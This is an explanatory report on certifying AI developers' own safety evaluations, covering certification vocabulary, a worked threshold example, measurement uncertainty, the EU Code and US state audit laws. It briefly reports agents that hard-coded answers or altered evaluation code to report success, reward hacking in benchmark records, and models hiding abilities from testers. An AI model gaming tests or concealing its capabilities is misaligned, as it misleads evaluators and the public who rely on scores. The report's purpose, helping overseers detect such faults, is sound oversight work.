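# Certifying safety evaluations that AI developers run themselves: validation, comparability and interoperability

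## What developer-run evaluations are and what it means to certify them

A developer-run evaluation is a company's test of its own AI model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests and publish the results in a system card (also called a "model card" or "model report"), a document that accompanies a model's release. People outside the company then have to decide how much to trust the results.

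A central authority, meaning a public or publicly supervised body that sets a common standard, could help with that decision by certifying a developer's evaluation programme (the people, methods, tools, records and decision rules that produce its results). It could also check particular results or license outside bodies to do the testing. In each case, it would rely on a delegated organisation, which is whoever runs the evaluations, whether the developer, its contractor or a licensed outsider.

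### From a risk to a release decision

To test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer begins with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm and how. It might describe a person with some laboratory training who knows the outline of a method but keeps failing at the practical steps. The developer then works out what the AI model would have to know or do to get that person past the obstacle, and finds or writes a test of it. It is easy to choose a test that measures the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may reflect general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon.

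The test also needs a harness, the software around the model while it answers: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the number of retries and the budget. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. Without it, a low score is ambiguous, and it is reassuring only if the model really lacks the capability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that a low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw the capability out, or that safeguards nobody tried hard to break held the score down.

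One OpenAI release illustrates the remaining steps. On 30 October 2026 the company launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the learned parameters) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer requests. On a test of biological-risk knowledge that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI scored each model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, both below the test's indicative threshold of 80% for "High" capability. OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what capability safety training may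 be masking. By this measure, GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0%.

The same weights produced two scores fifteen points apart, and whether GPT-Rosalind-6 scored above or below the threshold depended on how refusals were treated. After the adjustment, the model exceeded the High thresholds on three of four biological tests, and OpenAI kept it in the High class.

Developers set such lines in advance in a written policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of capability, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High is the level below Critical. Crossing a line does not usually stop a release. In the two-stage process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, when a model crosses a threshold, the developer must apply mitigations, test whether they work, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6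 only to organisations that can show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and control over who gets access. The same pattern held in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, along with its statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

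Some thresholds rest on judgement rather than a number. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it. This matters for certification because an auditor can check whether a company followed a numerical rule, but when the rule is a judgement, the auditor can establish little more than that the right people weighed the right evidence.

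Developers gather the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a preparedness section with a separate entry for each biological test, including the knowledge test, followed by a section on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is more helpful in one respect, because it separates the tests OpenAI used to assess High biological capability from those for Critical capability, and both from "additional informational assessments", so a reader can see which scores bore on the classification. Anthropic also publishes some of its reasoning separately. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, presents the company's case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims.

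Cards vary in how much detail they include. McCaslin and colleagues list what a reader needs to know, including the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, a human score for comparison, and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. They found that developers frequently leave out basic details of their methods. Their standard explicitly covers only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluation, so a complete report can still describe a bad test.

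### Who assesses whom

Outside AI, certification has a fixed meaning, defined in ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations maintain for all testing, inspection and auditing. A standards retailer lists the second edition, ISO/IEC (2020), as current.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses something it provides itself. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in it; such assessors include customers and regulators who act for consumers or the public. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside firm hired by a developer is still doing first-party work if it acts on the developer's behalf and under its control.

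A company's own statement that it meets a requirement is a declaration, while the same statement from a third party is certification. Accreditation is a third-party statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent at specific kinds of assessment. In a full arrangement, an accreditor vouches for a certifier, the certifier vouches for a developer's evaluation programme, and the programme produces a score. A reader of the score relies on all three, but the developer may well be the only one who ever looked at that score.

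ISO/IEC distinguishes verification from validation roughly by whether a claim concerns the past or the future. Verification confirms that a claim about a past event is true, such as that a model scored 54% on a test. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, such as that this score is a fair basis for letting the public use the model. For AI evaluations, result validation includes both, because the score must be correct and must support the claim the developer bases on it.

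People who write about AI use most of these words more loosely:

- "Third-party" often means anyone from outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum counts among third-party assessments the work of outsiders who extend a developer's own capacity in a busy period. Where the developer controls that work, ISO/IEC would class it as first-party.
- "Second-party" sometimes means a paid contractor. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quotes a comment by three advocacy groups that uses it so. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary the contractor is again first-party if the developer controls it.
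- "Programme" is, for ISO/IEC, another word for a scheme, the rulebook under which assessors work. A developer's evaluation programme is the thing that assessors would examine under such a rulebook.

The Forum acknowledges the gap and says that it plans a later publication to match its terms to the established ones.

Strict use of the ISO/IEC vocabulary also causes problems for the phrase "programme certification". A regulator that inspected a developer's evaluation programme and issued the statement itself might well count as a second party, because it acts for the public, and ISO/IEC has no term for a second party's statement. A developer's evaluation team is also a body that performs tests, so a third party that formally recognises the team's competence is arguably accrediting it, as accreditors do with laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. A third party that attests to the company's processes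 is certifying them, as with the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The looser sense of programme certification is the useful one for policy. In this sense, it is a formal statement, by someone with standing to make it, that an evaluation programme meets a standard, and not directly a statement about any one result.

Such a statement applies only within its scope and is not permanent. The issuer can repeat its assessments at intervals to keep the statement valid (surveillance), restrict it for a time (suspension) or cancel it (withdrawal). According to ISO/IEC, the assurance it gives is not by itself a legal guarantee.

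### Two developers and a line at 60%

An invented example illustrates the difference between programme and result. Developers A and B each give a new model the same 200-question test of hazardous knowledge. A reports a score of 62% (124 correct answers) and B reports 54% (108). The authority requires stronger safeguards before release for any model that scores 60% (120) or higher, so A must add them, while B can go ahead as planned.

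Here, a result is right if it is close to what the model would score when competent testers follow the authority's standard, and a programme is sound if its methods, records and checks would normally produce right results. The definition requires only closeness because 200 questions are a sample of those that could be asked. The standard error of B's score is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly seven points either way. B could do everything properly and report 54% for a model that would score 60% on a much larger set of similar questions.

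B is the greater concern, because a score wrongly below the line lets a developer release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A score wrongly above it costs A some money and causes some delay. B's 54% could have come about in four ways.

Suppose first that B's programme is sound and the figure is right. An auditor certifies the programme, and someone else re-runs the test and gets about 54%, which is consistent with the figure.

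Now suppose that the programme is sound, but on this occasion a fault in the grading script marked 16 correct answers as wrong. The model actually got 124 right, the same number as A's. An auditor who came in the spring and found careful people with good records was justified in issuing a certificate. That certificate is still in force, although the score is eight points too low. Re-running the evaluation with a working script would expose the error immediately.

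B's programme could also be badly run and still produce a correct 54%. Suppose nobody records which version of the model they tested, one person both builds the harness and grades the answers, and the team chooses which run to report after seeing several. A competent auditor would refuse the certificate. A re-run would confirm the number without revealing that B's next one may be worthless.

In the final case, the programme is unsound and this makes the result wrong. B always tests with refusals switched on and counts every refusal as a wrong answer. This model refused 30 questions but could have answered 24 of them correctly, which would have given it 132 correct answers, or 66%. The auditor objects to the method but doesn't learn the true score. A tester who re-runs the evaluation using B's written procedure will get 54% again, while one who works from the authority's standard and gets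 past the refusals will find something near 66%.

| B's programme and result | What a programme audit shows | What a re-run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programme, right result | Nothing amiss; certificate issued | Score confirmed |
| Sound programme, wrong result | Nothing amiss; certificate issued, error missed | Error found |
| Unsound programme, right result | Weakness found; certificate refused | Score confirmed, weakness missed |
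| Unsound programme, wrong result | Weakness found, true score unknown | Error found with a better method, repeated with B's own |

The table assumes that auditors and re-runners do their jobs perfectly, so it overstates how well both perform. Its general pattern matches what the Frontier Model Forum reports from its members' practice. The Forum writes that replication often reveals implementation errors, unexpected sensitivity to small prompt changes, and biased scoring. A methodology review catches design faults but cannot catch errors that arise only when the test runs. Replication is also expensive and requires a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts, which outsiders often struggle to get.

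Small errors of this kind do happen, and they can fall near a threshold. On the day it launched GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a score in the card for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out eight weeks earlier. The score was for the World Class Bio test, run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, and it dropped from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original run had web search switched on, while the models in the comparison had run without it. No real threshold lies between the two scores, but the invented one at 60% does. The correction is little evidence of whether SecureBio or OpenAI has a sound programme, because good organisations also make such mistakes, and this one was caught.

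A re-run that disagrees with the original does not prove an error either. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts that test which requests they refuse. The same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models held steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. If a test of that model's safeguards had been run before the rise and repeated after it, the two runs would have measured different behavior. Tests of knowledge may well be steadier, though a model that refuses more will also score lower on those unless the testers correct for it.

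The table omits one possible fault. B's programme may be well run and its 54% correct, but the 200 questions may be too focused on book knowledge to show whether the model helps anyone at a laboratory bench. Re-running the test will never reveal this, and an auditor will notice it only if the standard requires a judgement on what the test measures. The other way to find out is to have outsiders test the model using methods they choose themselves. SecureBio did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, receiving access on 26 October 2026 and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives as its main finding that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants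 with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio did not certify OpenAI's programme or repeat any of its results.

If the authority's standard lets developers choose their own harness, A's 62% and B's 54% can both be correct, but the eight-point difference may still come from how the models were tested. Comparability means that such a difference reflects the models themselves. Interoperability means that another organisation or jurisdiction can use B's records, results or certificate without repeating the work.

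### The position in late 2026

Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reported in November 2026 that much of the testing remains inside the companies, even as some of them call for independent assessment. Outsiders test some models on some subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, alongside OpenAI's own. OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice; in ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration. An NTIA page from March 2024 had already suggested that internal evaluations could be a principal object of verification by outsiders, to the extent that developers make them available. No authority that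 certifies a frontier developer's evaluation programme as such has come to light, though one may exist. A certificate for something narrower or broader, such as a company's management system, is easy to mistake for certification of the evaluation programme. The Frontier Model Forum says that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations are lacking, so anyone who wanted to certify these programmes now would first have to write a standard.

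## The case for certifying the evaluation programme

A developer has its model before anyone else does, along with staff who know how to test it and the computers to run each test many times. Certifying the evaluation programme would make use of these advantages by leaving the testing to the company, while the authority checks that the company tests well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's frontier AI law in similar terms: companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans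 for Responsible Innovation, proposes much tighter control through binding federal standards, but it also places the deepest technical expertise with developers.

Frequent model releases strengthen the case for certifying the evaluation programme rather than each result. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. Suppose an authority oversees five developers, each releasing three models a year and reporting ten tests per model. To check every result, the authority would have to re-run 150 tests a year, each with the right model version and harness, whereas it could inspect all five programmes in five visits.

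The tests also change. Once models get nearly every question right, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers write a harder one. A regulator that has learned to run the old test then has to start again, whereas a requirement to validate any new method before relying on it covers future tests too. Laboratory accreditors already allow for such changes through a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory add or change methods within a field where it has shown competence, without applying for approval each time.

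An inspector can also find things that a re-run would miss. Re-runs start from a reported score, so they can't reveal a test that the developer skipped, or five runs that it threw away before reporting the sixth. ARI similarly notes that examining a company's practices can show that evaluations never took place. Some of the risk arises before there is a published score to check. Gomez and colleagues observe that outside assessments largely miss the risks from companies using powerful models internally before release. An inspector could ask what the company tested before it gave its staff access to the model.

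All of this assumes that sound programmes usually produce right results, an assumption that aviation regulators and laboratory accreditors have relied on for decades.

### A certification from start to finish

Suppose that developer B, from the invented example of the 60% line, applies for a certificate. No certification scheme exists for frontier evaluations, so the likely sequence of steps is based on how accreditors and certifiers work in other fields.

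B and the certifier would first agree on a scope. It might cover question-and-answer tests of biological and chemical knowledge, run on text models with B's own harness, and exclude tests of hacking or misalignment. Readers of the certificate need to know the scope, because skill at grading answers to biology questions is little evidence of skill at running a simulated cyberattack.

The certifier then reads B's documents, including its threat models, the written procedure for each test, the studies that justify the methods, and the rule for deciding which run counts. Faults are easy to fix at this stage. If B has no rule for choosing among runs, the certifier can pause the application until B writes one.

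During the site visit, assessors compare the documents with what people do. One useful technique is to pick a score from an old system card, ask for the graded answers behind it, regrade some of them, and find out which version of the model produced the answers and who approved the score. Assessors would also want the computer logs of every run from that period, because a developer that ran a test six times and published the lowest score might have complete records for the run it published.

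Next, the assessors watch B's staff run a test to see how they react when the harness crashes halfway, when two graders disagree, or when the model refuses 30 of the 200 questions. If B counted every refusal as a wrong answer, as in one version of the example, a knowledgeable assessor would probably notice at this point, if not earlier from the documents.

The assessors write up their findings and grade them by severity. A missing date on a training record is minor, while a failure to record the model version is major because nobody can establish later which version B tested. For each major finding, B must identify the cause, fix it, and check whether the same fault affected earlier scores. Someone outside the assessment team then decides whether to issue the certificate, so that people who have spent a week with B's staff don't rule on their own work.

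A management system certificate normally runs for three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for surveillance. This is slow for AI, because at one release every 110 days, B could release three models between visits. A scheme for developers would need to require B to report important changes, such as a new harness or the departure of its head of evaluations, and give the certifier the right to return early.

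If B stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, and withdraw it if B doesn't fix the problem. Suspension only matters if something depends on the certificate; otherwise B just loses the use of a logo. An authority could, for instance, require an outside test of any model that B releases while its certificate is suspended.

### What assessors would examine under ISO/IEC 17025

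ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is the closest existing model for this kind of inspection. Accreditors can apply it to a manufacturer's own laboratory as well as an independent one, so a developer's in-house team could in principle qualify. The current edition, from 2017, was not written with language models in mind, but most of its requirements carry over fairly naturally.

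A laboratory that designs its own method must validate it by producing evidence that it suits its intended use. The laboratory can vary the test conditions to see how much the result changes, compare the result with one from another method, or try the method on something whose true value it already knows. B could reword its prompts, change the number of retries, and run the test on a version of its model trained not to refuse. If the score rose from 54% to 66% on that version, B would know that its usual procedure measured the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge.

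Validation is much harder for the claim people care about most, that a score shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Nobody has a collection of models known to have helped, or failed to help, real attackers. An assessor can check that B has a reasoned argument linking the score to the threat, but has little evidence to test that argument against.

The standard also requires a laboratory to identify the sources of its measurement uncertainty and evaluate the total. For B's 54%, the sampling of questions contributes a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose rewording the prompts contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and inconsistent grading contributes one of 1.5 points. If these sources are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(3.5² + 2² + 1.5²), or about 4.3 points.

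This can change the release decision. When an accredited laboratory declares that something passes or fails a limit, it must document a decision rule stating how it accounted for uncertainty. Suppose the authority wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose long-run score is exactly 60%. Under the normal approximation, a model would have to score below 60 − 1.645*u*, where *u* is the standard uncertainty. If B counts only the sampling of questions, the cutoff is about 54.2% and its model just passes. If B also counts prompts and grading, the cutoff drops to about 52.9% and the model fails. Two honest developers with the same 108 correct answers could therefore reach opposite decisions, and the one that had studied its test more carefully would have to add safeguards. An authority would have to specify which sources of uncertainty to include, or it would reward developers for not investigating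 them. Real scores can fall this close to a threshold, as GPT-Rosalind-6's did on the test of biological-risk knowledge.

The laboratory must set competence requirements for each role, authorise particular people for particular tasks, and monitor their work. Its records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. B's failure to note the model version would breach this rule even though its score was right. The standard also covers mistakes, so when OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's World Class Bio score, an assessor would have asked whether the company then checked its other scores for the same fault.

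An in-house team will find impartiality the hardest requirement to meet. A laboratory must identify risks to its impartiality and must not let commercial pressure compromise its work. Assessors could ask who can overrule the head of evaluations, whether the evaluators' bonuses depend on the launch date, and what happened the last time a bad result threatened a release. Good answers would reduce the risk, but the company that pays the evaluators would still profit from the release.

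### Certificates that cover something else

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. A certifier checks whether the company has such a system and runs it, whereas an assessor under ISO/IEC 17025 checks whether a team can produce valid results from particular tests. A company could well meet ISO/IEC 42001 with a mediocre evaluation team, provided it had a process for testing its models and acted on the faults it found.

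ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. These include what auditors must know and how long an audit should take. The standard should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more dependable, but the certificates still don't cover the quality of any given test.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, announced three more schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes each scheme.

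| BSI scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, the provider's quality management system and, where relevant, the model's capabilities and data, following the procedure in the EU's AI Act | For now, preparation for a legal assessment; BSI can issue the formal certificate only once it becomes a designated body under the Act |
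| Performance of language-model applications | A finished product such as a chatbot, for correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An independent evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| AI risk management | How well the provider identifies and controls the risks of one product, model or system, using a US government framework and ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |

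None of these would show that a developer is good at testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. In the performance scheme, BSI does run tests itself, but only to check whether an application does its job. The risk management scheme is closer in subject and could apply to a model, but its two reference documents are general guides to managing AI risk and contain no method for testing dangerous capabilities. Biometric Update warns buyers that such services are not interchangeable and suggests asking what is being assessed, against which requirements and by whom, and what the certificate will count for.

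### The EU's code and the internal auditor

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes much closer to specifying an evaluation programme. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models.

Signatories commit to running evaluations with scientific and technical rigour. The Code divides this into internal validity (the test is free of faults that would spoil the measurement), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, so that testers do not underestimate the model and are not deceived by one that hides its abilities. It must also match what realistic misusers could achieve. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested, and they need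 enough time, computing power and access to the model. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to a model already assessed or the developer searched early for such evaluators and found none.

Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 17025, but the emphasis on elicitation fills a gap in that standard, because a model, unlike a chemical sample, can underperform when it is prompted poorly. The phrase "state of the art" also allows the requirement to rise without an amendment to the Code, but an assessor has to decide what it demands in a given month, and two assessors may disagree. Signatories don't receive a certificate under the Code. They report to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission has the power to test models itself.

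Gomez and colleagues explain that the Code's eighth commitment also requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent. They propose giving this job to an internal audit function, as banks and listed companies do. The company employs or contracts its internal auditors, but they report to the board and not to the managers whose work they examine. They would normally see far more of the company's work than an outsider would, and see it more often.

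Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors examine whether dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behaviour. At the system level, they look at access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they ask who can approve a release and how concerns reach senior leaders. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they are the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases. They also go out of date the fastest, because ways of prompting and jailbreaking models keep changing. Governance audits cost the least and stay valid longest.

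The argument that a programme is more durable than its results applies mainly to parts such as committees and reporting lines, which affect scores least directly. The parts that determine whether a score is right, such as the harness, change almost as fast as the models do, so a certifier who came once a year might end up vouching mainly for the committees. Internal auditors could examine each new harness as it came into use, and the certifier could then read their reports and check a sample of their work.

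Independence is again the weak point. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access to secrets. They also report Jonas Schuett's earlier concern that auditors may not stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Their argument draws on auditing standards and practice in other industries, and a trial at a frontier developer would be better evidence.

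### Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

Three US states require large developers to write down how they manage risk and then to do what they wrote. California's SB 53 came into force first, in January 2026. Its core provision, section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it reviews those assessments before a release. The developer decides what to write on each topic. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, either in a system card or elsewhere. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

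New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same template. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely track those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, SB 315 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to undergo an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York.

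The Illinois audit is the closest thing in American law to an inspection of a developer's programme. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the outcome. The signed report must describe the audit's methods, assess the company's internal controls, and state whether the company substantially complied with the requirements or materially deviated from them. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards. It isn't clear what those standards are for a test of biological knowledge, or who will have the skills. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the profession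 described in the statute does not yet exist.

Suppose B promises in its framework to test every new model for hazardous biological knowledge, with refusals removed, before release. An Illinois auditor could discover that B skipped the test or left the refusals in, which is useful because readers of the system card couldn't be sure of finding this out. But the auditor's task is to establish whether B kept its promise. That doesn't clearly include checking whether the 54% is correct, and it certainly doesn't include judging whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

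The public will see only part of the findings. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. A company that follows this advice may well become more careful about what it lets an auditor write down, and a certifier of evaluation programmes would meet the same reluctance.

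### Whether conformity with one's own framework is enough

The main objection to these laws is that they hold each company to its own framework rather than to a common standard. Suppose company A's framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 60%, and company B's calls for them at 70%. Both companies then release models that score 66%. A adds the safeguards, B doesn't, and an auditor can truthfully report that each complied. B can also change its threshold later without anyone's permission, although California requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days.

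ARI's plan separates compliance assurance, which establishes whether a developer follows its published framework, from adequacy assurance, which establishes whether that framework meets a minimum federal standard. Under the plan, accredited outsiders could eventually do some of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

Defenders of the state laws reply that frameworks should be allowed to differ at first, because nobody yet knows which practices work. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible set of requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The later Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describes an evidence dilemma, in which a government may entrench ineffective rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed by waiting. On this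 view, the disclosures collect evidence for better rules later. If a regulator had fixed the 60% line in 2025, every developer might now be using the same poorly chosen test, and nobody would have learned whether expert exercises or laboratory trials predict danger better.

This is a good reason to start with different frameworks, but not to keep them. It also applies only if the frameworks are specific enough to compare, and the laws give developers an incentive to keep them vague. Illinois can fine a developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that promises "appropriate elicitation" is much harder to fine than one that promises 32 attempts per question with refusals removed. The incentive may be modest, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need an audit.

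California itself is moving towards common standards. An executive order in September 2026 raised the possibility of having outsiders verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from the expert group that the order had convened. The group wants the state, not the companies, to set baseline standards for all developers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature may reject these proposals, but they came less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the period of deliberate variety could be short. ARI's regulator, for its part, would draw on developers' published commitments when it set the minimum. The two camps therefore disagree mostly about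 when to fix a standard and who has the final word, and much less about where its contents should come from.

Programme certification doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end, because developers can share a measurement standard without sharing a limit. A laboratory can use ISO/IEC 17025 to show that it can measure lead in paint, but the standard doesn't set the permitted amount of lead. An authority could likewise require A and B to validate their tests, state their uncertainty and keep full records, while letting each keep its own threshold for now. This would answer the objection as it applies to the quality of the evaluations, but not as it applies to the thresholds. B could be certified, measure its model's score correctly at 66% and keep excellent records, and still be allowed under its own framework to release the model without stronger safeguards.

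## The case for checking the results themselves

When B reports a score of 54% against the authority's threshold of 60%, the people affected by B's model rely on that score being right. A certificate for B's programme shows only that B usually gets such scores right. Certification would not have caught the faulty grading script that lowered B's score by eight points, but a check of the score itself could have.

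Checking results also shows how reliable the certificates are. If an authority re-runs 50 evaluations from certified developers and finds that eight of the reported results are materially wrong, it knows that its standard or its assessors are missing something. An authority that only inspects programmes could keep issuing certificates for years without discovering the problem.

B also benefits from a score below the line. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given the record of that approach in other industries. If an authority checks the results, outsiders can rely on evidence for some of what they would otherwise have to take on trust, though how much depends on what the developer lets the authority see.

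### Recalculating the score and reading the transcripts

In the check that needs the fewest resources, the authority recalculates the score from the saved answers, the questions and the grading code, without running the model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies this approach to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It combines the saved record of a run with the grading code and repeated runs to establish whether the evidence supports a score that a benchmark has already recorded. For example, the method can catch a recorded pass that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce.

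In B's case, rerunning the same grading script would give 54% again, because the script is broken. The authority would need its own grader, but wouldn't have to regrade everything. B marked 92 of the 200 answers as wrong, but 16 of those were right. If a biologist regrades 20 of the 92, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 16 is about 99%.

Recalculation depends on honest and complete records, and it reveals little about how the model arrived at its answers. To learn that, the authority has to read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects cases in which agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to write, returned hard-coded solutions, or changed the evaluation code to report success. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*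 (2026) audited 2,385 agent records from 15 benchmarks. It found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking (scoring points in a way the test's designers did not intend) in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark and 66.7% of the tasks in another.

Most of these faults make a model look more capable than it is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating the model is worse, and transcripts can expose that too. A reader could see, for example, that the model refused 30 questions, that a tool crashed halfway through, or that the agent ran out of budget just before it finished.

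Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so researchers have built software to search them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes two such tools. One, Docent, has found models that ignored their instructions and benchmarks with several unsolvable problems. Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute developed the other, Inspect Scout. Inspect Scout's users have worked through the design of a scanner for refusals, the fault in B's unsound programme.

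These tools also make mistakes, so *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across benchmarks, manually reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts. The paper also provides a good argument for reading transcripts at all. It had already finished evaluating an agent that came with the benchmark TAU-bench when its analysis showed that the agent's worked examples included actual test questions, a problem the scores alone had not revealed. An authority would also want to read some transcripts that the software did not flag, because otherwise it would not learn what the software misses.

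### Running the test again

A re-run uses the same questions, model and harness. The luck of which questions B chose therefore can't explain a difference between the two scores, so even a fairly small difference is meaningful. If B reported 54% and the authority gets 62%, the remaining innocent explanation is that the model's answers vary from run to run. The authority can measure that variation by running the test several times.

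A re-run is weak because the developer knows the questions. A developer that wanted a low score could train its model to answer those particular questions badly, and the authority would get the same low score. To catch this, the authority can write an equivalent test to the same specification and keep it secret.

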